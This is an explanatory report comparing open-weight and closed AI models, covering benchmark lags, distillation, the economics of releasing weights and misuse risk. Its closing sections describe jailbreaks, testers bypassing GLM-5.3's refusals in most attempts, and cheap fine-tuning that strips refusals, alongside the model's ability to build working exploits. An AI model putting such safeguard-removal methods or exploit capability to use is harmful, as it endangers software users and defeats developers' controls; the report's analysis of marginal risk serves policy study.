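Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or not. Its questions may spread online and end up in the training data, or a developer may try many small changes and keep those that raise the score. Epoch and Ihle's team both suspect that open-weight developers do this more than closed ones, which would explain why open-weight models trail by more on private questions than on public ones. Ihle's team also speculates that the lag is longer still on real work, because closed developers have more business customers to learn from.

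The private tests are biased the other way, toward overstating the gap. To keep their questions secret, testers often run open models through outside hosting companies that promise to store nothing, rather than on the developer's own servers. Some of these companies run the models badly, causing hard-to-spot errors that slightly lower the scores. OpenAI also had access to part of FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark, which may have raised its models' scores. The actual gap may therefore be shorter than eight to ten months, though it is probably longer than four to six.

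None of these estimates covers the stronger closed models that developers keep in-house, so the lag behind the best existing model must be longer, though outsiders can't work out by how much.

Even for a single model, the measured gap depends on the benchmark. Llama 3.1 405B was level with the closed frontier on Epoch's index and 71 days behind it on Raschka's. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*, which averages four tests from each period, says this release was when open models caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from the first months of ChatGPT. By its measure, open models didn't match GPT-4o until December 2024, when DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5.

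Gaps in months also can't be converted into gaps in points at a fixed rate, because frontier progress comes in jumps. In the first five months of 2026, the average gap on Epoch's index was 8 points, which Epoch equated with four months. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 166 on the same index. Ten weeks later, Fable 5.2 scored 8 points higher, setting a record of 174, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights had come out five days before. The new record left it much further behind in points but did not change how many months it trailed the model it matched.

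For this reason, two government bodies' accounts of the cyber gap sound contradictory. AISI reported a narrowing lag of four to seven months, while CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, called GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. The two then tested Kimi K3 together. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a benchmark on which models must turn a known flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall and the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). After a jump as large as April's, a model can be only a few months behind and still score less than half as much.

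### Published methods and shared designs

Much of what an open-weight developer needs to catch up has been published. DeepSeek, for example, published its method for training R1 along with the weights. In this method, the model attempts mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program can check, and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct answers. Other developers could start from this description instead of working out OpenAI's secret method.

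Designs spread the same way. Raschka (2026), in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, compared ten open-weight architectures from January and February 2026, and a few components recur in this family of models:

- A mixture of experts divides a layer into many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them. Alibaba's Qwen3 has 235 billion weights and uses 22 billion for any one token. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick uses 17 billion out of 400 billion. The model can store a lot of knowledge without a matching rise in the cost of running it.
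- Multi-head latent attention makes long texts cheaper. A transformer keeps a record of every earlier token so that it can refer back to it, and this technique compresses the record. DeepSeek introduced it in 2024 and Moonshot adopted it for Kimi K2.
- QK-norm rescales the numbers that a model compares when it decides which earlier tokens are relevant. This keeps them from growing out of control during training.

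A developer that reaches the same capability later can also use less compute. Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) scored 148.2 on Epoch's index after an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 training operations. Grok 4, a closed model from xAI, had scored 147.4 six months earlier with about 5 × 10^26, or 86 times as many. Epoch AI labels the Grok figure speculative, and xAI may have used its compute inefficiently, so the reduction from arriving later could be much smaller. Even a tenfold reduction, though, would let a company with far fewer chips stay within months of the leaders.

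### Staff, and further training of an old base

People who change jobs also carry unpublished methods. Before founding Moonshot, Yang Zhilin wrote papers on language models with researchers at Google. Nobody has measured how much of the catch-up comes from such moves. Job changes probably help competitors in the same city more than competitors abroad, and most leading open-weight developers are in China while the closed leaders are in the United States.

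Open-weight developers also save time by not repeating pre-training for every release. Its product, the base model, can support several generations of further training. DeepSeek's record shows how far this goes, because R1 and V3.2 both descend from V3:

| Model | Date | Estimated training operations | Epoch index |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 133.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 142.2 |
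| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 |

DeepSeek gained 13 points in a year by training the same base model further, using about a quarter more compute. The best closed models have been improving by about 14 points a year, so this was nearly enough to keep up with them.

Z.ai did the same. It made GLM-5.3, which can write working attacks on a web browser, by further training an existing base model. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) dates GLM-5 to February, GLM-5.2 to June and GLM-5.3 to August 2026. A developer that already has a base model can respond to a new closed model in weeks. But further training can improve an old base only so far, and the developer must eventually pay for a new one.

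### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. In its original form, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. For the next word after "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give Canberra 90% and Sydney 6%. The student learns more from these probabilities than it would from the single word "Canberra". Training minimises the sum −Σ p log q over all possible next words, where p is the teacher's probability for a word and q is the student's. The sum is smallest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

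A closed model's API usually returns only text, so outsiders have to distil from finished answers. They send the closed model (the teacher) many requests, discard answers that fail some check, such as code that doesn't run, and fine-tune their own model (the student) on the rest. They can also have the teacher grade the student's attempts. A million answers of 5,000 tokens each would cost $200,000 at Fable 5.2's price, compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars it takes to develop a leading system. The student benefits from the long trial and error that the teacher's developer paid for to find out how to produce good answers.

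But a student model can copy only what its teacher shows, and OpenAI showed users a summary of o1's reasoning instead of the raw text. Imitation alone also won't make a student better than its teacher, and a weak base model gains little from its teacher's answers if it can't learn to produce similar ones on new problems.

Sources disagree about how much of the catch-up is due to distillation. In November 2026, an American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models, so developers who do this have a reason to keep quiet about it. The closed companies also have a commercial reason to emphasize distillation.

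Some evidence fits the official's view. A student model trained on answers to likely questions should do well on familiar tests and worse on unfamiliar ones, and Ihle and colleagues found that pattern. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind at release, while Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind, and Amazon, as an American company, has more to fear from breaking a rival's terms of service. Neither fact proves much, because ordinary training for public tests would also produce the first pattern, and Amazon may have aimed for a cheap model rather than the best possible one.

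The evidence on the other side is somewhat stronger. DeepSeek's R1 came close to o1 even though OpenAI had hidden o1's reasoning, which would have been the most useful part to copy, and DeepSeek's published method works without a teacher model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was available through Moonshot's API on 23 October, 52 days after Anthropic released Fable 5.1, the model it matched. In that time Moonshot could have collected Fable 5.1's answers and fine-tuned on them, but it could hardly have pre-trained a large model as well. It must already have had a strong base model, so distillation from Fable 5.1 could have contributed only to the later stages of training. Earlier closed models may also have contributed, if only by accident, because the web pages that developers collect for pre-training now contain a lot of AI-written text.

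Training the same base model with and without a closed model's answers could settle how much distillation helps open models catch up. Outsiders can't work this out from published weights without a full account of the training data. For now, the most defensible reading is that distillation shortens the last stretch of catching up, but isn't much use until a developer has compute, a good base model and competent researchers.

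### How far methods have converged

Chinese and American developers of open-weight models have converged on many of the same transformer components, and both train their models with rewards for solving problems whose answers can be checked. Closed developers publish too little for a direct comparison of designs, but the short lags are indirect evidence that they use similar methods. If closed developers had a fundamentally different and better method, it would be hard for open-weight developers to match their results within months using published techniques.

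A persistent lag means that the leaders have something the others get late or not at all, such as data or compute. Another possibility is feedback from users. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, expects closed developers to be able to dominate open-weight models in one technical area, potentially by using reinforcement learning on live user feedback. A company that serves millions of people from its own machines can learn every day from which answers they accept, while a developer gets no feedback from people who download its model's weights and run them privately. If this feedback becomes a large part of training, a rival could know exactly how a closed model was trained and still lack the most important data.

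Lambert also doubts that the race will end. He wrote in Interconnects that closed models "keep unlocking even more valuable tasks", which leaves open ones in "perpetual catch-up", and that the cost of a task falls sharply once an open model can do it. On this view, the lag could stay at a few months for years. Companies with closed models would earn their money from the newest tasks, while open models took over the older ones.

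Today's models are similar partly because developers copy each other. A company that is months behind and short of chips has good reason to copy a design that already works rather than risk an untested one. The similarity is therefore poor evidence that no other approach would work. If a developer found a better approach and kept it secret, rivals could take much longer to catch up through the usual channels.

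## Why developers release or withhold their weights

Open-weight models stay within months of the frontier only because some companies pay to train them and then release the weights for free. Most do this for business reasons. It makes the most sense for a company that earns its money from something other than the model, or whose model is not good enough to sell at a high price.

### What a company gains by publishing weights

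A company with the second-best model struggles to sell access, because paying customers usually want the best. Free weights give them a reason to switch and put pressure on the leader's prices. Meta can afford a price war because it makes its money from advertising. *Meta Sparks A Price War*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes Mark Zuckerberg's complaint that other developers' pricing "is very extreme and has very high margins". But Meta was then promoting a closed model, Muse Spark 1.1, which it sold cheaply through an API in July 2026, so a company can undercut the leader without releasing its weights.

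Free models still need computers to run on, so companies that rent out computing power gain from them. Alibaba publishes Qwen models and charges customers to run them on its cloud. Amazon does the same with Ergo. Anyone can download it, but Amazon is making it fastest on its own chips. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reports that Ergo produces 2,200 tokens a second on Amazon's new hardware, compared with just over 400 on its standard service.

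Nvidia has a related financial motive, which Lambert (2026) describes in *Open-source AI without Jensen*. If a few giant developers buy most of its chips, they can afford to design their own and stop buying, whereas free models create many smaller customers who can't. Lambert also thought the funding for open models depended heavily on Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. After Huang resigned in November, Lambert expected much of it to disappear.

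Publishing weights also brings in outside work. Hugging Face counted more than 150,000 published adaptations of Alibaba's Qwen models by August 2026. *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) reports that researchers in the United States and China once ran their experiments on Meta's Llama models but now default to Qwen. Alibaba can therefore apply many of their findings directly to its next model. Much of the outside work never reaches Alibaba, though. A hospital that fine-tunes Qwen on its own records, for example, has no reason to share the result.

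Customers who distrust a foreign supplier may still use its weights, because they can run the model on their own machines without sending data abroad. This matters most to Chinese developers, whose APIs many Western companies would avoid. Releasing weights doesn't remove the distrust entirely. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) observes that Western open-weight models attract far more users than Chinese ones of the same size and performance. Amazon told reporters that customers had asked specifically for an open-weight model from an American provider, according to *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* (Mzekandaba, 2026).

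### What it gives up

Suppose again that a model costs $5 billion to train and $1 per unit to run, and that its developer would break even at $1.50. Once the weights are public, a hosting company can sell the same model for $1.10 and make a profit, because it has no training to pay for. This competition starts immediately. On the day Meta published Muse Spark Open, seven outside platforms were selling access to it, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

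Developers try to recover some of the money through licences. A company that earns more than $20 million a month across its whole business needs a separate agreement with Meta before it can deploy Muse Spark Open. Lambert notes that other prominent developers use similar clauses to get a share of hosting companies' revenue. No court has tested Meta's licence, and Lambert expects many users to ignore it. Moonshot also sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for twelve days without competing hosts before it published the weights.

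Publishing weights also deprives the developer of feedback from people who run the model privately, and makes imitation easier. Rivals can distil a closed model by training their own on its answers, but published weights also give them the model's probabilities for every word and a finished base model they can train further.

Developers also withhold weights to limit misuse. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, gave both security and performance as reasons for generally keeping the company's most advanced technology closed (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). Outsiders can rarely tell how much each motive matters, because frontier models are usually both the most dangerous to release and the most profitable to keep closed.

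Muse Spark Open shows how hard it is to infer a developer's motives from its decision to release weights. Meta gave the model extra safety training before release, but by then anyone could download two stronger Chinese models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Publishing it therefore probably added little risk and cost Meta few sales, so a company that cared only about profit could have made the same choice as one that cared only about safety.

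### A formal model of the choice

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats openness as something a developer can adjust, like a price. Openness here covers weights, documentation, tools and licence terms, and the paper represents it with a single number, η, between zero and a fixed maximum.

Their economic model has two developers, a customer that builds an application on a developer's AI model, and the customer's users. In the first period, only one developer, the incumbent, has an AI model to offer. It chooses how open to make that model and charges either a high or a low fee per unit of use. The customer then decides how much work, Q, to put into adapting it. More work makes a better application, which people use more, and the economic model sets usage equal to Q. The work costs cQ²/(1 + η), where c is a constant and η is openness, so greater openness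 makes the work cheaper.

In the second period a rival arrives with a low fee, and the customer chooses between the two developers. The incumbent's earlier openness helps the rival, because the customer can reuse published tools and settings with the new model. This divides the cost of adapting the rival's model by 1 + η. But what the customer learned in the first period applies only to the incumbent's model. This divides the cost of staying by 1 + kQ, where k measures how much the customer learns from each unit of use. The other terms are the same for both developers, so the customer stays if kQ is at least as large as η.

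Openness encourages the customer to use the incumbent's model and gain experience with it, but also makes leaving easier. Xu and colleagues find that the incumbent will choose one of three strategies. The table shows them for the values in their main illustration, where the customer earns 5 per unit of use, c is 1, the two possible fees are 2.5 and 0.5, and the maximum openness is 1.5.

| Learning (k) | Strategy | First fee | First openness | First-period work (Q) | Customer's later choice |
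|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.1 | Leaves |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.7 | Stays |
| 0.26 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.41 | 5.4 | Stays |

When learning is weak, keeping the customer would cost too much, so the incumbent opens fully and earns what it can. When learning is somewhat stronger, the incumbent restricts openness just enough to make the customer stay. When learning is stronger still, the incumbent cuts the fee, and the customer uses the model so much that the experience gained outweighs the help openness gives the rival. As k, the strength of learning, rises, openness first falls and then recovers, so a company can become more closed and then more open again without changing its principles.

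In the model, a law requiring full openness could also backfire. At k = 0.26, such a law would raise openness only from 1.41 to 1.50, but that is enough to make the customer leave. The incumbent then has no reason to keep its initial fee low, so it raises the fee from 0.5 to 2.5, and first-period work falls from 5.4 to 3.1. Second-period work rises slightly, but total welfare (all the companies' profits plus the users' benefit) falls by about 3%. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap. Subsidies for using AI can fail similarly, because in some cases the incumbent raises its fee by more than the subsidy.

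With these numbers, though, the trap exists only when k is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the upper limit of the model's range. Below about 0.257, the law either raises welfare or leaves it unchanged. The trap can also disappear if some of the customer's experience carries over to the rival's model. The result is a reason to check how prices would respond, but a weak argument against openness requirements in general.

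Some of the assumptions fit the market poorly. Xu and colleagues treat the two developers' models as equally capable, whereas real customers choose between models that are months apart. They also assume that the customer ignores the future when deciding how much to adapt the model, and that only the incumbent sells access to its model, however open it is. They point to Alibaba, which both publishes Qwen and sells hosting for it, but other companies can host published weights too. A developer that tried to "harvest" with a high fee would immediately lose its customers to those companies. The analysis therefore applies better to documentation, tools and fine-tuning access, or to weights under a licence that restricts hosting, than to weights anyone can host.

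### Whether models are becoming a commodity

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argued in March that AI models had become commodities, products like wheat that buyers choose on price because one supplier's is as good as another's. Grogan wrote that open models had reached frontier performance and that DeepSeek had built R1 for a reported $6 million or less, so expensive training no longer protected anyone from competition. He added that customers could replace one API with another in an afternoon.

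He argued that cloud companies had hidden this weakness by investing in developers such as Anthropic, which spent much of the money on those same companies' computers, while each round of investment supported a higher valuation. He expected the profits to go instead to companies with private data, cloud infrastructure or long experience of running AI in places like hospitals and banks.

Grogan's financial evidence, that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was profitable, soon went out of date. Latent Space's *Anthropic files for $2T IPO in 2 weeks* reports that Anthropic's October filing for a stock market listing showed an operating profit of $1 billion in the second quarter and a margin of 85%, presumably before the cost of research. Commodity sellers don't usually keep margins that high. The $6 million figure is also a poor guide to the cost of competing, because it probably leaves out trial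 runs.

Grogan's argument about the cloud companies was stronger. Anthropic got 48% of its revenue through cloud partners, so they benefit from the success of closed models as well as open ones. Amazon is one of these partners and a large investor in Anthropic, and can profit whether a customer picks Claude or Ergo.

Free weights also won't make AI nearly free while chips are scarce. Lambert wrote in November that "truly commoditized intelligence" was still very far off because compute was so scarce. If hosting companies can't get enough chips to meet demand, they can charge well above their costs, even for a model they didn't pay for.

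### Lambert's forecast of a division of labour

Lambert calls himself one of open models' biggest advocates, but he doesn't expect them to catch up everywhere. In mid-2026, he forecast in Interconnects that open models would increasingly do repetitive work inside software and business systems, where the task stays the same and cost matters. Closed models would dominate as assistants to knowledge workers, who constantly bring them new problems. He had earlier pointed out that companies often set up an open model once and never replace it if it works well enough. Several companies building AI agents had also told him they wanted small, cheap models for particular tasks, which few developers offered.

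The test results that Amazon (2026) published for Ergo and twelve other models fit this forecast fairly well. The table gives the best score for each kind of model on four of the tests.

| Test | Best open-weight model | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tasks (GDPval-AA) | 89.0 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 90.8 (Opus 5.5) |
| Workplace automation (AutomationBench-AA) | 73.3 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 76.4 (Fable 5.2) |
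| Amazon's own software tasks | 65.4 (Ergo) | 85.3 (Opus 5.5) |
| Amazon's very long tasks | 20.5 (Ergo) | 72.6 (Fable 5.2) |

Open and closed models perform almost equally well on the first two tests, as Grogan would expect, but very differently on the last. Amazon wrote the last two tests and had a strong incentive to make Ergo look good, so the closed models' lead on those tests is more convincing.

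The same results suggest that the boundary moves, as Lambert's idea of "perpetual catch-up" implies. On the very long tasks, Ergo and Kimi K3.1 Pro have both already passed two closed models of the previous generation, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, which scored 7.3 and 5.7.

Customers and service companies are also specialising open models after release, by fine-tuning them. The main open-weight releases of autumn 2026 were huge models for coding and agents. Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), Mistral's Large 4 has about a trillion and Muse Spark Open has 816 billion. Lambert (2026), in *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models*, describes fine-tuning of this kind as becoming one of the main things the open-model economy sells, though he has founded a non-profit that works on it.

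Grogan, Lambert, and Xu and colleagues all think experience from real use is valuable, but they disagree about who ends up with it. Grogan, like Xu and colleagues, thinks it goes mainly to the company that builds the application. Lambert expects closed developers to collect it through products such as Claude Code and use it to stay ahead. If application builders keep the experience to themselves, closed developers can't use it that way, and a builder whose experience carries over to other models can switch to an open one.

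### What the companies did

Meta's policy changed most. It published the weights of its Llama models through 2025, then launched Muse Spark in April 2026 as its first AI model without open weights, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. On 10 August it published Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-weight model distilled from Muse and small enough to run on a laptop. Meta also promised to open the larger Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Patience's *Meta Reopens Its Models* (2026) noted that Meta had launched that model as closed only five days before.

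It ended up taking nine weeks. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in the meantime and would not say whether it would release the weights. On 12 October Meta launched a stronger closed model, Muse Wonder, and three days later it published Muse Spark Open, which Lambert believes is version 1.2 with added safety training. Zuckerberg had recently suggested that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret, but Meta now does the same.

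OpenAI, which had long kept its models closed, reached a similar arrangement in August 2025, when it published gpt-oss under a permissive licence while withholding the weights of its flagship models. Alibaba, which built its reputation on open Qwen models, launched Qwen4-Max in November 2026 without releasing the weights, Bloomberg reported. All three companies now publish some models and sell access to more capable ones.

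Other developers release the weights of their best models. Moonshot has done this throughout its Kimi series, from K2 in July 2025 to K3.1 Pro, as did Mistral with Large 4. Thinking Machines Lab's open Inkling 2 Small beat the larger GLM-5.3 on Amazon's software tasks, 51.3 to 44.3, but scored 6.0 on the very long tasks. These developers are all behind the closed leaders, so they have less to lose by releasing their weights.

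### Prices and use

Open models are cheaper, but the discount on the best of them is moderate. In September Mozilla found that the best open model scored three points below the closed leader at 60% of the price. Closed models compete on price too. According to SnipVote's *Meta releases its first frontier model, Muse Wonder* (2026), Muse Wonder costs $20 per million output tokens, half of what Anthropic charges for Fable 5.2. Open models are priced close together. Amazon reports that Ergo costs $1.41 per task on its software test and Kimi K3.1 Pro $1.58.

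Nobody has a reliable figure for how much people use open and closed models. Downloads don't show whether anyone runs a model, and private use leaves no public record. In *How big is the open model economy today?*, Lambert (2026) relies mainly on data from three start-ups that host open models and from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. He calls all such measurements "incredibly imprecise". The large cloud companies probably host a lot of open models too, but he has not seen them publish separate figures. These sources suggest that demand for open models is growing quickly, but not that it is growing faster than demand for closed ones.

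### A division by age

Both practices continue. The newest and most capable models are closed, and open ones follow some months behind. Wang still expects open-source AI to dominate the sector, but his own company's releases fit this pattern better than they fit his prediction.

The division between open and closed developers should last as long as companies that are behind benefit from publishing their weights and the leaders benefit from withholding theirs. An open-weight developer that caught up would then be tempted to withhold its best model's weights, as Alibaba has done. Moonshot is the main counterexample so far, since it published Kimi K3.1 Pro when it was only about two months behind the frontier on a general index.

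The supply of open models is less secure than the demand for them. In mid-2026 Lambert expected Chinese open-weight developers to run short of money first, possibly before the end of the year, and their models to show the effect three to nine months later. Kimi K3.1 Pro's strong results can't refute that forecast, because the slowdown would appear in 2027. Amazon and Alibaba can pay for open models out of their cloud revenue, but Moonshot and Mistral have no such business. If investors stop funding them and hosting companies won't share their income, Moonshot and Mistral will have to charge for access or train less ambitious models.

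## How releasing weights changes the risk of misuse

A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up most of its means of stopping people from misusing the model. The added danger depends on what attackers could already do without the model, which is hard to measure. For years this danger was largely hypothetical, because open-weight models were poor at the most dangerous tasks. That changed in August 2026 with Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which builds working cyberattacks about as well as a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected partners in April.

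### Which safeguards survive

A closed developer can protect its model in at least six ways. The table lists them roughly in the order someone trying to misuse the model would encounter them.

| Safeguard | In a closed model | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The model has learned to decline dangerous requests | They stay in the model until a user removes them |
| Input and output filters | Separate programs block dangerous questions and answers | They work only if whoever runs the model installs them |
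| Monitoring | The developer looks for signs of misuse across many requests | The developer sees only the requests sent to its own servers |
| Account bans | The developer cuts off a customer it has caught | The customer can run a private copy |
| Updates | The developer fixes a weakness for everyone at once | Users can keep the old version |
| Withdrawal | The developer takes the model offline | Copies remain in circulation |

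Trained refusals are the only safeguard contained in the weights themselves, and they have gaps even before anyone tampers with them. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, gave GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, 30 cyberattack requests that stated a malicious purpose (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). The model refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past refusals). But it never refused in ten longer tasks that involved building an exploit (a working attack on a software flaw). Security professionals do the same work legitimately, so without an openly malicious request there was little to set off a refusal.

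CAISI regards these results as a lower limit on how easy the model is to misuse, because its testers used only prompts. Someone with a private copy can also change the weights.

The non-profit SaferAI got an even starker result. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive cyber tasks, and none of its biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it. CAISI's capability scores can overstate what attackers get from closed models, because CAISI tests those models with their outer filters off, whereas the public gets them with the filters on. For an attacker who can't get past the filters, a weaker model that refuses nothing may be the most useful one available.

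Closed models' safeguards fail too. The Next Web reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Criminals can buy access through other people's accounts, and a thief who copied the weights would escape every control outside the model. But the developer of a closed model can block a jailbreak or close a misused account once it discovers them, so an attacker can't count on either for long.

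Some outside control remains after weights are published, at least for the largest models. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights, far too many for a home computer, so most people would use a hosting company or rent data-centre chips. A hosting company can run filters and ban customers, just as a closed developer can. But it can technically run the model without these controls, and a criminal can choose the least careful host or rent machines and run the model without a host.

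### Marginal risk

If criminals use an open-weight model in an attack, it doesn't follow that the release caused the attack. They might have managed with an older model, a jailbroken closed one or ordinary hacking tools. Marginal risk is the part that the release adds:

marginal risk = probability of harm with the release − probability of harm without it

Suppose the chance of a major attack on a hospital network next year is 10% if a developer keeps its weights private and 11% if it publishes them. The marginal risk of publishing is one percentage point. If such an attack would cost $5 billion, publishing adds $50 million in expected damage, which can be compared with the benefits. The marginal risk can be negative if defenders use the model to prevent more attacks than it makes possible.

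In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) traces this use of marginal risk to Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues. In their 2024 paper, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, they asked anyone who warned of a danger to describe the threat and the existing risks and defences before giving evidence of the risk that open models added. They checked earlier studies against this standard and found too little research to establish the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. Many of the studies showed that a model could give dangerous information but did not check whether a search engine could give it too.

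How much a release adds to the risk of misuse also depends on who the attacker is. Zhang says developers often leave this vague, and proposes describing attackers by their technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. An intelligence agency with hundreds of skilled hackers may gain little from a model that greatly helps a small criminal gang. A wealthy gang with no knowledge of biology might gain a lot from a model's help with computers but nothing from its help in a laboratory. A single figure for the marginal risk of a release averages over all these attackers, and a test with the wrong kind of participant can miss the danger completely.

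### A baseline that keeps moving

The marginal risk of a release is measured against a baseline, the level of risk without that release, and every earlier release raises that baseline. If 20 developers publish models one after another, and each model raises the existing risk by 2%, the total rises by a factor of 1.02^20, or about 1.49. A yearly chance of a major attack that started at 10% would end at almost 15%, even though no single release added more than 0.3 percentage points and each developer could truthfully say that its own model made hardly any difference.

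If three companies are about to publish equally capable models at about the same time, each can point out that holding back would achieve nothing, because attackers would use the other two. The marginal risk of each release is then close to zero, even though the combined risk of all three could be large. This calculation is correct for a company that controls only its own model, but it is a poor guide for a government that could restrict all three.

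Measuring every release against a fixed date, such as the start of 2024, would prevent the drift. But it would also attribute the effects of the first nineteen releases to the twentieth developer, even though banning the twentieth model would not undo them. Zhang notes that even a simple comparison requires agreement on what would have happened otherwise, which is often hard to reach.

The marginal risk of releasing a model's weights often depends on how long attackers would otherwise have waited for someone else to release a similar model. If Z.ai had never published GLM-5.3, the next open-weight model of similar ability would probably have been Kimi K3.1 Pro, which arrived on 4 November, about two months after GLM-5.3's weights. By this estimate, the release of GLM-5.3 gave attackers a two-month head start. A column on the legal site Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors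 "an unwinnable battle" and argues that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone can run a model like Mythos 5 at home. This is a good argument against relying on restrictions for ever, but a delay is still useful because software companies can use even two months to repair flaws.

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August and held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that the company had trained the model on hacking tasks in controlled environments to make it better at finding flaws. Its ability to exploit them also grew. According to the model card, *GLM-5.3*, cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" as Z.ai expanded the later stages of training. The company acknowledged that it would have no control over how people changed or used the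 model once it released the weights.

GLM-5.3 is a further-trained version of GLM-5.2. Z.ai had already published GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, so another group with enough chips and suitable training tasks could in principle have made a similar improvement without telling anyone. A developer assessing a release therefore has to consider which capabilities others could add to the model as well as which refusals they could remove.

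The clearest measurements come from ExploitBench, a public test based on 41 flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. It is usually scored by the share of 16 milestones it completes, which range from reaching the faulty code to running any program the attacker likes.

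| Model | First available | ExploitBench score | Source of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (closed) | April 2026 | 57.2% | CAISI |
| Claude Mythos 5 (closed) | June 2026 | 78.0% | Z.ai |
| GLM-5.2 (open weights) | June 2026 | 24.4% | Z.ai |
| Kimi K3 (open weights) | July 2026 | 32.2% | Z.ai |
| GLM-5.3 (open weights) | August 2026 | 54.4% | Z.ai |

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports Z.ai's figures. Results vary slightly between testers (CAISI measured 21.4% for GLM-5.2), so gaps of a few points mean little. GLM-5.3 roughly matched the first Mythos model but was far behind the second.

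Anthropic then ran its own tests. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, concluded that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build exploits from start to finish without human help. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026), a Spanish-language account of the study, reports that the model produced 50 complete exploits in 410 attempts at ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. These success rates, 12% and 14%, are close enough that the difference could be due to chance. Even a 12% success rate is useful to an attacker, who loses little from a failed attempt and can try again. If attempts were independent, ten of them would have a 72% chance of producing at least one success. In practice, some flaws are much harder to exploit than others, and repeated attempts help less with those.

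A second test comes closer to measuring marginal risk because it included GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2. On 100 tasks drawn from flaws in open-source programs, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 6%. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. The release of GLM-5.3 therefore added an ability that GLM-5.2 lacked.

Both tests used flaws that were already known. In a third, a human expert worked with GLM-5.3 over a day but gave it less than an hour of attention. The model found several unknown flaws in a popular browser and combined them in a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic says it told the browser's maker about them.

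Anthropic's testers bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, depending on the technique, and none of the same techniques worked on Claude with its safeguards on. Making a version of GLM-5.3 with the refusals removed cost about $4,400 in computing time on the first try. The refusal rate fell from above 90% to between 2% and 12% on three standard sets of harmful requests, with almost no loss of ability. Few attackers would need to spend that much, because other developers had published similar versions within days of the release. Blanco cites The Decoder's caution that the safeguard tests didn't run any code. The tests therefore showed that the model would help, but not whether the help would have worked.

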